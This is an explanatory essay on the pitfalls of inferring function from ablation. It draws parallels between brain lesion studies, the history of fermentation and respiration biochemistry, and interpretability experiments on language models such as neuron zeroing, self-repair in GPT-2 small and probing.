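Ablations in networks can still go wrong in practice. A bug in the code can, for example, apply an ablation to the wrong layer. Rounding can also hide small effects, since many models run on numbers with only two or three significant digits. In the experiments described below, the author found this format too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons and switched to a more precise one. Researchers can fix both problems with existing tools, whereas Goltz could not fix the problems with his water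 jet using the tools he had.

### Choosing the replacement value

Whether a value of zero amounts to "nothing" for an ablated neuron depends on what the neuron normally does. Zero looks like the natural replacement value because it seems to mean the neuron is contributing nothing.

Suppose we add a third neuron to the loan network from the first section. Its activation is 3 for every applicant, and the network adds this to the score, so applicant A now scores 17 and applicant B scores 10. If the lender approves anyone with at least 15, setting the third neuron to zero lowers A's score to 14, and the lender turns A down. Copying the neuron's activation from B's run into A's changes nothing, because both activations are 3. So the decision depends on the neuron even though the neuron carries no information about A.

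Setting a neuron's activation to zero tests whether the output depends on the neuron's contribution at all, including any part that never varies. Replacing the activation with its value from another input, as in activation patching, tests only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. Both tests are valid, but people who say that a neuron "represents" something usually mean the second kind of effect.

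Setting a neuron to zero can also give it a value it never takes in normal use. This puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, which may itself cause some of the damage. Using the neuron's average activation instead does not always avoid this problem. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average might be 5, which never occurs. A value copied from another input is one the neuron does take, but it may not fit with the activations around it.

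### Twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gives an example in which the choice of replacement value changes the whole result. The first of the paper's two studies tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten questions about capital cities. Each question offered two options, such as Paris as A and Stockholm as B. Yavuz measured the *margin*, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one.

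For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons from two of the model's layers. Six were the neurons that lowered the margin most when ablated one at a time by being set to zero. The other six came next in a ranking by estimated effect. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer.

Setting all 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%. Doing the same to 12 random neurons, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, left it almost unchanged. The selected neurons passed other checks as well:

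- Yavuz measured all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 and found that the effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of its neurons.
- The subsets that did most damage on the original question also did most damage when Yavuz rephrased it.
- On ten new questions, a group chosen in advance cut the margin by 24%.

Many researchers would have been happy to say on this evidence that they had found the neurons with which the model recalls capitals.

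Yavuz then kept the same neurons and changed the replacement value. Substituting activations from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most, whether or not the two questions had the same correct letter. Substituting the neurons' average activations over other capital questions also had almost no effect.

This happened because the neurons behaved much like the fixed bonus in the loan network. Their activations had a median size of 2.53, but typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. A rough calculation shows that this is enough to account for the results. The effect of a small change to an activation is roughly proportional to the size of the change. Setting a typical neuron in the group to zero changes its activation by 2.53, about 21 times as much as replacing it with its average. If zeroing the neurons lowers the margin by 27%, replacing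 their activations with their averages should change it by a little over 1%, or less if some activations rise while others fall.

The random neurons did not expose this because they were also set to zero, and controlled only for the possibility that zeroing *any* 12 neurons would do as much damage. Yavuz had chosen most of the selected neurons because zeroing them, or an estimate of its effect, suggested a large loss. Such a search finds neurons with a large, steady activation and a strong influence on the margin, and a random neuron is unlikely to have both. The selected group would therefore have done more damage than the random one whether or not it carried any information about Paris.

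Passing the other checks was not evidence of such information either. A constant contribution is present on every question, so removing it harms answers to rephrased and new questions similarly. Someone who saw only these results could easily mistake that contribution for reliable knowledge.

Yavuz concludes only that there is no evidence the neurons carry question-specific content. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so the neurons might still signal something those questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. Values from a different kind of text could test this. Anyone who copies activations between inputs must choose which inputs to compare, and a neuron that responds identically to all of them will look irrelevant. The study is also small, with one model, twenty questions and a single random group for each question.

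Zeroing does not always give misleading results. In the paper's second study, which used riddles that take two steps to answer, Yavuz selected another set of neurons by zeroing. This time, replacing the neurons' values with those from a different riddle did about as much damage as setting them to zero. An experimenter who had tried only zeros could not have told this case from the earlier one.

Calling the first group "capital neurons" would be a conceptual error by the test in the previous section. Yavuz zeroed exactly the intended neurons and recorded the results precisely. The mistake would be assuming that a group carries an answer's content if zeroing it does more damage than zeroing random neurons.

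Lesion researchers face the same ambiguity and have fewer ways to resolve it. Killing or silencing a neuron is like setting it to zero, and no surgeon can make a monkey's neurons fire as they did on some other trial. The acetylcholine fibres may be an example. If they turn out to explain the old reversal results, it could be because they keep the anterior cingulate cortex working, without carrying any information about which object has food under it. Staining cannot distinguish between these two roles. Researchers studying a network can answer the corresponding question with a few more runs, if they think to ask it.

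### Passing fibres and neurons with several functions

The warning that a lesion may not have removed what the surgeon meant to remove therefore barely applies to trained networks. Researchers still need to check their code and avoid overwriting more of the residual stream than the question requires. The damage that follows a removal still does not show what the removed part contributed, and researchers now have to consider the replacement value as well.

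One objection is that networks have an equivalent of passing fibres, because a single neuron often serves several functions. A researcher who ablates such a neuron to study one function will disrupt the others too, just as suction disrupted whatever functions the passing fibres served. The two cases are alike in their symptoms, since one intervention has two effects and the investigator may attribute both to the function under study.

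But the two kinds of error have different causes. The neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex are separate from the fibres running past them, so a better tool could destroy the neurons and spare the fibres. A neuron with several functions carries all of them in a single number, its activation. Neuron 1 in the loan network responds to both income and debt, and no replacement value removes its response to one while leaving the other intact for every applicant. The network also uses neuron 1 for both, whereas the orbitofrontal cortex did not use the passing fibres. Crediting that region with reversal learning was therefore probably false, at least for macaques, while calling neuron 1 "the debt neuron" is incomplete.

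With complete access, a researcher can separate the two responses by changing what the neuron receives instead of what it produces. Suppose the researcher feeds B's debt of 3 into neuron 1 and leaves everything else in A's run alone. The neuron's activation falls from 5 to 3 and A's score falls from 14 to 10. Only debt acting through neuron 1 causes this 4-point drop. The experiment is easy here because the network's inputs are labelled "income" and "debt", whereas the thousands of numbers that feed a neuron in a language model are unlabelled.

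## Recovery in brains and compensation in networks

Exact ablation lets an experimenter know which part was removed, but not what the remaining parts will do next. In an animal, those parts can keep changing for weeks, so the function that investigators assign to the missing part can depend on when they test the animal.

### Three ways a lost function can return

In 1861 the American physician John Call Dalton described pigeons that moved very clumsily after damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and then recovered well. According to Finger, Koehler and Jagella (2004), in *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*, Dalton saw two possible explanations. The rest of the cerebellum might have taken over the work of the destroyed part. Or it might have been able to coordinate movement all along, but the injury had temporarily disabled it.

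Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, later built a theory on the idea that an intact brain region can shut down temporarily when a lesion elsewhere cuts off some of its input. He called this *diaschisis*. The region usually recovers within hours or days. Monakow used diaschisis to explain why damage to the right side of the brain can temporarily disturb speech in right-handed people, most of whom rely on the left side for speech.

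A function can also return through relearning, in which the patient or animal practises until it finds another way to do the task.

| Process | What changes after the lesion | Does it need practice? | Did the destroyed part do the job before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | The animal acquires a new way to do the task | Yes | Probably |
| Takeover | Another region assumes the function | Often | Yes |
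| Recovery from diaschisis | The regions that do the job regain their normal activity | No | Not necessarily |

An investigator who tests the animal late, after it has relearned the task or another region has taken over the function, may conclude that the destroyed part was unnecessary even though it used to do the job. Testing early, during diaschisis, may lead the investigator to attribute a distant region's function to the destroyed part. Waiting makes this second error less likely but the first more likely.

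Monakow warned against equating the place where damage causes a symptom with the place that performs a function. He thought only symptoms that remain after diaschisis has passed could be evidence for localization, and that even these were risky evidence because distant regions still lack some of their input. He also doubted that regions often take over the functions of others, since he could not see how a region could adopt a new function without harming its own.

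Takeover and diaschisis are still difficult to tell apart. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, note that they can overlap because the brain probably starts to reorganise immediately or very soon after an injury. They count a distant change as diaschisis only if the injury directly causes it, it correlates with behaviour, and it tends to fade. Many changes visible on brain scans do not clearly meet the behavioural criterion. For example, damage to one cerebral hemisphere often lowers metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, but researchers have not tied this to any definite symptom. The link to behaviour is more convincing for some strokes deep in the brain. One patient developed severe amnesia after a stroke in the left anterior thalamus, and metabolism fell in the posterior cingulate cortex, which is distant from the anterior thalamus but connected to it.

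Waiting does not always isolate the effects of the damaged area either. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke* describes an experiment in which the area of depressed cortex was still about 13 times as large as the stroke at the chronic stage.

### Silencing and lesions in rats and zebra finches

Comparing the effects of temporarily silencing a brain region with those of permanently removing it can show how misleading an early test can be. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) made this comparison for learned skills in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. An animal uses its basic movements all day, so the experimenter cannot stop it from practising them after a lesion, but it can practise a learned skill only when it has the opportunity.

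Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers already knew that rats without a motor cortex, a region involved in controlling movement, still have this skill when first tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The drug reached a much smaller volume than the lesions had, yet the rats' paw movements became disordered and they hit the target interval far less often. Tests lasted only 10 minutes, to keep the rats from adapting.

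Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the comparison began by accident, when an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex. Bence Ölveczky, who led the laboratory, then decided to destroy the area permanently. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever as well as before, even though silencing the region had made it look essential to the skill.

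The rat's circuits for this skill are largely unknown, so the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing for two days, and then sang much as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

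Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. They attempted this in 11 birds and analysed the four in which they destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

| Time after the lesion | Song | Activity in HVC |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Singing resumes after about 1.3 hours, with some songs badly degraded | Background activity drops sharply, then recovers; the pattern during song is very different |
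| Second day | Back to normal | Largely recovered |
| Third day | Normal | Differs from the original only as much as recordings normally drift |

HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif. These birds sang while they recovered, so their recordings alone cannot rule out practice. The birds with lesions on both sides are better evidence because they had not practised before their first normal songs.

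A computer simulation suggested how HVC might recover. It modeled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, aided by input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons failed to fire, and the chain slowed or stopped early. The chain ran to the end again once the neurons had become excitable enough to fire about as often as before. Real birds sang more slowly and broke off more often just after the lesion, as the simulation predicted, but Otchy and colleagues could not exclude other mechanisms.

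They call an input *permissive* if a circuit needs it to work but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the circuit cannot get elsewhere. The third neuron in the previous section's loan network was permissive because it added the same 3 points to every applicant's score. If it were removed, lowering the lender's threshold by 3 points would restore every decision without giving the network any information about applicants. HVC seems to have adjusted in a similar way.

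Rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task, and young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, so it would also be wrong to call these regions unnecessary. The lesions show only that the animals could perform the skill without these regions once they had learned it.

The case against the motor cortex is also weaker than the case against Nif. In the finches, HVC regained its earlier pattern of activity, as expected if it had been producing the song's timing all along. Nobody made an equivalent recording in the rats. The argument there is that another region could not, without practice, have taken over a sequence of movements so specific to each animal. But the results would also fit a standby circuit that already stored the sequence and needed a few days to become effective.

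By the test set out earlier, it was a conceptual error to infer from the immediate loss of song that Nif was responsible for it, because perfectly precise silencing would have disrupted the song too and led to the same inference. Recording from HVC would have helped to correct the mistake, but researchers often lack such recordings. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* notes that experimenters rarely measure the indirect effects of their manipulations. When Li, Chen and colleagues used light to silence small patches of mouse cortex, activity fell well beyond the lit area, because the surrounding neurons had lost their usual input.

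### Compensation within one forward pass

A network with frozen weights doesn't heal or relearn, so the effect of an ablation doesn't change over time. But removing one component's contribution from the residual stream can change what later components add in the same forward pass. If those changes make up for some of the loss, this is *compensation*, which researchers studying language models usually call self-repair.

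The standard example is the *indirect-object task* in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, here the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task that includes three *name-mover heads*, attention heads that help write the correct name to the output.

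Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report an average margin of 2.57 in favor of the correct name. Ablating all three name-mover heads raises the direct contribution of eight *backup heads* to this margin from 0.57 to 1.68. The margin falls by only 0.28, about a tenth, which makes the name-mover heads look fairly unimportant.

Researchers can block this response by ablating the name-mover heads while holding the backup heads at their activations from the unaltered run. The margin then falls by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backup heads can respond. The smaller loss measures the effect of removing the name-mover heads when the backup heads can compensate, while the larger one is closer to what the name-mover heads do in an ordinary run. Both measurements are exact, but researchers still have to define "contribution" before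 they can state a single figure for the name-mover heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random activations and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and still found compensation. It was strongest in the middle layers, where changes further along restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred next token. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They asked whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the layers that compensate for its loss.

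Some of this compensation came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score, but lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it. Suppose an early component adds 1 point to a token's score, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the neuron appears to have repaired 0.7 points of damage.

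In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models to look for compensation on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's own contribution to it. They found compensation in many later heads, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

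Part of the compensation came from *normalization*, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from particular MLP neurons that stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably had no single explanation.

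### Finding backups by ablating in combination

A backup head that does nothing until other heads fail is hard to find by ablating one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that it can be impossible. Their example has a main part, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*. In simplified form, the output is

output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

where *q* is 1 if the main part is working and 0 if it has been ablated. Both *b* and *n* have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0, and *n* does not affect the output at all.

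| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| *b* | 1 |
| *n* | 1 |
| Main part | 1 |
| Main part and *n* | 1 |
| Main part and *b* | 0 |

In the intact network, *b* and *n* have the same activation. Ablating either one or slightly changing its activation has no effect, because *b* is multiplied by 1 − *q*, which is zero. Any score based on these measurements is therefore the same for both. Their effects differ only when the main part is removed.

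The theorem still allows complete access to reveal the backup, since anyone who can read the formula can see that it contains *b* but not *n*. But in a real network the formula involves millions of weights, and working out what each component would do under every possible ablation is much harder than here.

Gong and colleagues therefore measure each component's effect twice, with the main components present and with them ablated:

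score of a component = size of its effect with the main components ablated − size of its effect with them present

The size of an effect is based on how much ablating the component changes the score of every possible next token. It is the variance of these changes, weighted toward tokens that the unaltered model considered likely and averaged over many prompts. Calculating it does not require knowing the right answer. A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or if ablating it has the same effect in both conditions, while a backup scores above zero.

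If the three name-mover heads are the main components, GPT-2 small's other 141 heads are the candidates, and scoring them takes 284 runs per prompt. Testing all combinations of heads would take far more runs, but this method requires the researcher to know the main components in advance.

On the indirect-object task, the score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that used only the intact network reached 66.5%, and measuring effects only after ablating the name-mover heads reached 75.8%. Gong and colleagues also searched for other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name-mover heads did. When those sets were used as the main components instead, the figure fell to 40%. So the score did not just detect heads that become important whenever the model is damaged.

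They then held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original activations while ablating the name-mover heads. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held fixed instead. This is strong evidence that the selected heads produce much of the compensation, whether or not they all appear on the earlier list of backups.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 12 further tests, the score usually agreed with a direct measurement of how much each head compensates, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In each of eight other language models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also improved the circuit more than adding the next most active heads of the relevant type.

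### Compensation as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation does not require any component to become active after an ablation. In their account, the compensating components already oppose the main one in the intact network, and ablation removes what they were opposing, as with the neuron that subtracted 0.7 points.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried a little over half of the verdict.

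Instead of switching the core off, they varied its signal by degrees. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The *dose*, λ, measures where a value lies relative to these two:

- λ = +1 is the neuron's normal value, 6
- λ = 0 is the midpoint, 4, which favours neither verdict
- λ = −1 is the partner's value, 2

On this scale, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. This removes the neuron's signal about truth and also pushes the activation well past the value for the opposite verdict. Zero might correspond to a different dose for another pair of statements, so the choice of replacement value also affects how much compensation a researcher sees.

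At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much another unit, such as a later neuron, supported the correct verdict. They did this by giving the unit the activation it would have had on the partner statement and recording how much the margin fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E(λ) is the unit's contribution at dose λ, and is negative if the unit opposes the correct verdict. The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's signal. The slope γ (gamma) measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

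One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. In the intact model (λ = 1), the line gives it a contribution of −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.33 at λ = 0 and +0.40 at λ = −1. A researcher who compared only −1.06 and +0.40 would see the neuron switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might describe it as compensating. According to the law, the neuron responds to the core in the same way at all three values of λ.

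Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for networks in general, because the researchers had selected units associated with words for truth and falsehood. They fitted each unit's line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these test doses, depending on the model.

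These results are evidence that the response is smooth and already present at the normal dose, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly curved lines predicted the new measurements better than straight ones, and that the law fails beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off.

For each unit, they also used the weights to calculate how closely the pattern the core writes into the residual stream matches the pattern the unit responds to. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Researchers can therefore use the weights to partly predict which units will compensate before running an ablation.

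Ahmad and colleagues applied the law to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name-mover heads as the core. Of the ten later heads that the core could influence, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including the third name-mover head.

### Where the two accounts differ

The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof also fits the law, although the two accounts seem to contradict each other. A dormant backup does nothing in the intact network, while a counterweight is already active there. If the main part is turned down gradually, ablating *b* reduces the output by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the dose. This is a straight line with an own value of 1 and a γ of −1. At the normal dose the two cancel, so *b* has no effect, even though the formula already includes its response to the main part. A single ablation measures only the sum of own and γ, so it cannot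 show that both are large.

The real backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly active before any ablation, contributing 0.57 to the margin. Gong and colleagues found that the heads' contribution grows as more name-mover heads are removed. This looks more like a gradual response than a switch, though removing three heads one after another is a coarse test.

The accounts differ more over which heads compensate. Gong and colleagues emphasise the eight backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues measured the steepest slope, −0.89, in a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The steepest slope of any backup head is −0.13. On this evidence, much of the compensation comes from a head that suppresses the right answer less, and comparatively little from heads that take over promoting it.

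Gong and colleagues' score would tend to miss such a head because it is designed to find components that become more important. When the name-mover heads are removed, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so its effect shrinks and its score is negative, even though this reduced suppression can compensate for the loss. The experiments also intervene differently: Gong and colleagues remove the name-mover heads' output, while Ahmad and colleagues move it towards the output for the other name. Applying both measurements to the same intervention would show how much each kind of head contributes.

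Neither account is yet established as a general explanation. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and a small circuit in GPT-2. They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that it played a much larger role on ordinary text. The causes of compensation may differ between tasks and between ablation methods.

### The later test that a frozen network lacks

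In the rats and finches, researchers discovered the error by comparing the immediate effect of silencing with the effect of a lasting lesion. In a frozen network, researchers can measure only the immediate effect. By inference from the animal experiments, an ablation in a network resembles a muscimol injection, and repeating it cannot replace the test ten days later. A component that only keeps others in their working range will look responsible for the behaviour every time it is ablated.

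Network researchers can partly make up for this by choosing a component's average activation as the replacement value. This preserves the component's steady input, so it would have identified the third loan neuron as permissive. It would work less well for a component whose supporting input changes from moment to moment, as Nif's did in the simulation.

The closest equivalent of a lasting lesion is to keep the component ablated and retrain the rest of the network. But training on the task gives the network practice, so it might relearn the function elsewhere. A researcher who then called the component unnecessary would make the opposite mistake. Otchy and colleagues avoided this by withholding practice. A researcher could do the same with a network, for example by running it on text that contains no examples of the task and adjusting only the constants that set how easily each neuron becomes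 active, until the neurons' average activations returned to their levels before the ablation.

If the behaviour came back, its details could help show whether the old mechanism was producing it. Otchy and colleagues had reason to think that the rats were using their old skill because each animal's movements kept their peculiarities. Similarly, a network that made the same unusual errors as before would probably be using its old mechanism, while one that succeeded but made different errors might have found another.

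## Missing intermediates and recorded activations

An investigator can also assign a function to the wrong part without removing anything, by measuring only the start and end of a process. Suppose sugar goes into a flask and alcohol comes out. One enzyme that did the whole conversion would give the same measurements as a dozen enzymes working in sequence. Since one enzyme is enough to explain the data, investigators tend to assume there is only one.

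They can do better if they find an *intermediate*, a state or product that the process passes through. If sugar first becomes some compound X, there are two conversions to explain, and anyone who still thinks a single enzyme is responsible has to argue that it performs both.

### Buchner's zymase

In 1897 Buchner ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press and added sugar. The mixture usually began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour, and after three days he recovered alcohol from it. The juice still fermented sugar after he had filtered out the yeast cells, so fermentation did not need living cells. But *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* credited the fermentation to a single substance, zymase, which Buchner called "undoubtedly a protein". He could not determine how many proteins had taken part by measuring what went in and what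 came out.

*Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel, 1986) recounts that two of Buchner's contemporaries, Neumeister and Wroblewski, argued for many enzymes, but also proposed that these were linked into complex structures in the cell's living substance. Buchner and others wanted a purely chemical explanation and rejected both ideas.

Ten years later, Buchner was prepared to give up the idea that a single enzyme ferments sugar. Lactic acid sometimes accumulated in his yeast juice and sometimes disappeared when he added it. He suspected that sugar turns into lactic acid, which then breaks down into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Buchner (1907), in *Cell-free fermentation*, accepted that this would require two enzymes. He thought Pasteur had found no lactic acid in live yeast because a living cell has plenty of both enzymes, so the second uses up the acid as fast as the first produces it. Intermediates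 in a smoothly running process are often hard to detect for this reason.

Buchner had picked the wrong compound, because lactic acid is the end product of a similar process in muscle and not a step on the way to alcohol in yeast. It was still sound to reason from an intermediate to a second enzyme.

### An intermediate that biochemists isolated and dismissed

The London biochemists Harden and Young found that adding phosphate to fermenting yeast juice temporarily sped up the fermentation. The juice turned the phosphate into a sugar compound called hexosediphosphate, which biochemists now know is a step in the pathway. Harden and Young isolated the compound, found that it fermented only very slowly, and decided that it must be a by-product. According to Bechtel, they were applying a standard maxim of their field, that an intermediate in fermentation must ferment as quickly as sugar itself.

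Bechtel attributes the slow result to enzymes that the experimenters had destroyed in making the juice, but he adds that the maxim can mislead whenever a pathway is more than a simple sequence. Starting from an intermediate between sugar and alcohol should save time, but the early steps of fermentation also convert ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, into ADP, which later steps need. An experimenter who adds only hexosediphosphate skips the steps that supply the ADP, so the later steps can run short of it.

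Researchers did not apply the maxim consistently either. In 1914 Neuberg and Kerb proposed a pathway through a compound called methylglyoxal, which living yeast could not ferment at all. Experimenters attributed this to having added the compound from outside the cell. *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* lists as a further problem that methylglyoxal does not appear in fermentation. Biochemists still treated the proposal as the leading account for about twenty years, while rejecting another intermediate that they had a sample of.

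In 1933 Gustav Embden proposed that the intermediates of glycolysis carry phosphate. Other laboratories had already published much of his evidence but had interpreted it differently. One of his proposed intermediates, for example, was a compound that its discoverer had taken for a side-product. Some biochemists still believed that the isolated compounds were not true intermediates. *Some Highlights of the Early Period of Bioenergetics* dates the end of that belief to 1936. By the end of the decade biochemists had worked out the main steps of the pathway.

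By the test set out earlier, Buchner's conclusion that there was a single enzyme was an error caused by an experimental limit. With a minute-by-minute record of every compound in the juice, he would have seen several appear and disappear, and by his own 1907 rule he would have inferred more than one enzyme.

Juice with all its enzymes intact would have removed only part of the reason hexosediphosphate was dismissed. The compound was already known, but a false rule about what counts as an intermediate led researchers to exclude it from the pathway. Under that rule, measuring its slow fermentation more accurately would have strengthened the case against it.

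### The high-energy compound that did not exist

Biochemists studying respiration made nearly the opposite mistake. When a cell burns food with oxygen, electrons pass along a chain of proteins and release energy. The cell stores much of that energy by attaching phosphate to ADP to make ATP, but nobody knew how the energy got from the chain to the ATP. In fermentation, a compound picks up phosphate as the sugar breaks down and passes it to ADP. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that respiration works in a similar way, with energy-rich compounds forming at several points along the chain.

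Many laboratories tried to identify these compounds. Mitchell (1978) recalls in *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* that by 1965 the field was "littered with the smouldering conceptual remains" of failed candidates, and that the search continued into the 1970s. Mitchell was not a neutral witness, since this was his Nobel lecture for the theory that replaced Slater's.

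In that theory, which he first set out in 1961, the chain moves protons from one side of a membrane to the other. This creates a difference in proton concentration and electrical charge, and the protons flow back through an enzyme that uses the flow to make ATP. The intermediate is this difference between the two sides of the membrane, so chemical purification could not have isolated it.

The theory explained some facts that had been hard to explain with Slater's. ATP production seemed to require a membrane, and a few chemically unrelated substances, such as dinitrophenol, could stop it while respiration continued. On Mitchell's account, the membrane has to hold the protons back, and these substances let them leak through. Experimenters also found that a large artificial proton gradient could drive ATP production. *A protet-based model that can account for energy coupling* (2024) questions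 how much those experiments prove, but textbooks teach Mitchell's account.

With a complete inventory of the molecules in a mitochondrion, the compartment of the cell where respiration takes place, Slater's generation could have ended their search quickly. No compound on the list would have been the intermediate they were looking for. Without an inventory, a failed search proved little, because the intermediate might have been too scarce or too short-lived to detect. This experimental limit explains much of the delay.

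It doesn't explain why they were looking for a compound. That expectation came from fermentation, and an inventory of molecules alone would not have corrected it, because the same molecules can be present whether or not there are more protons on one side of the membrane. A perfect record of every proton's position would have included the gradient, but someone would still have had to think of it as a candidate.

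Allchin (1992), in *How Do You Falsify a Question?*, argues that the controversy was settled by a collection of demonstrations that justified a new set of questions, rather than by a crucial experiment that decided between two answers. Mitchell also points to a lack of contact between people who studied metabolism and people who studied membrane transport. The verdict is again "mixed", although here the conceptual error came first and the experimental limit helped it survive.

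### Every state on record

Researchers can save every intermediate value a network computes, including the activations of every attention head and neuron. In GPT-2 small, for example, the residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token, and each of the 12 layers updates them, which makes 92,160 numbers for a ten-token sentence. Later layers receive no input beyond these saved values, so there is no counterpart to the proton gradient that instruments missed.

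Complete access should therefore prevent Buchner's error, because a researcher can inspect the activations between input and output before crediting one component with the whole computation. Harden and Young's problem is harder to avoid. They had the intermediate but had to decide whether it was a step in fermentation or a by-product, and a network researcher has to make that decision about thousands of activations at once.

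### Decodable information and used information

Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier or formula that predicts some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a sentence is in the past tense, that information is *decodable*. Decodability does not by itself show that the network works out the tense and then uses it.

The loan network from the first section shows what can go wrong. For applicants A and B, and any others for whom neuron 1 is active, this formula gives the applicant's income minus debt:

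income − debt = (2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2) / 3

Applicant A's activations are 5 and 4, so the formula gives 2, which is correct (3 − 1). For B it gives −1, which is also correct (2 − 3). A researcher might claim that the network first subtracts debt from income and then bases the score on the difference.

To test this, the researcher can change the supposed intermediate and see whether the score changes. Setting A's activations to 2 and 10 changes the formula's result from 2 to −2, which would mean that A owed more than A earned. But the score, 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2, stays at 14. The network uses income and debt but never uses the difference between them, which the probe computed.

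*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which trained language models similarly encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. The same problem arises with brains. The paper also cites a study of human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

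Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. This resembles what biochemists did when they added a suspected intermediate to yeast juice, and the result can be just as hard to interpret.

### Scar and Simba

Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" takes two steps: identifying the main character as Simba, then recalling that Scar killed Simba's father. Simba isn't named in the question, so if a language model answers "Scar" by following these steps, Simba is an intermediate that exists only in the model's activations.

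Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this kind for the second study in the paper on neuron groups and tried them on three small language models. The models answered nearly all of the single steps separately, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions in their first wording. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly by a reasonable margin, defined as the score for the right answer minus the score for the intermediate.

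The experiment used activation patching. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"), recorded the activations of 12 MLP neurons at the last token, and copied them into the same neurons during the two-step question. Yavuz selected a different set of neurons for each question, much as in the first study, but measured the effect of patching them instead of zeroing them.

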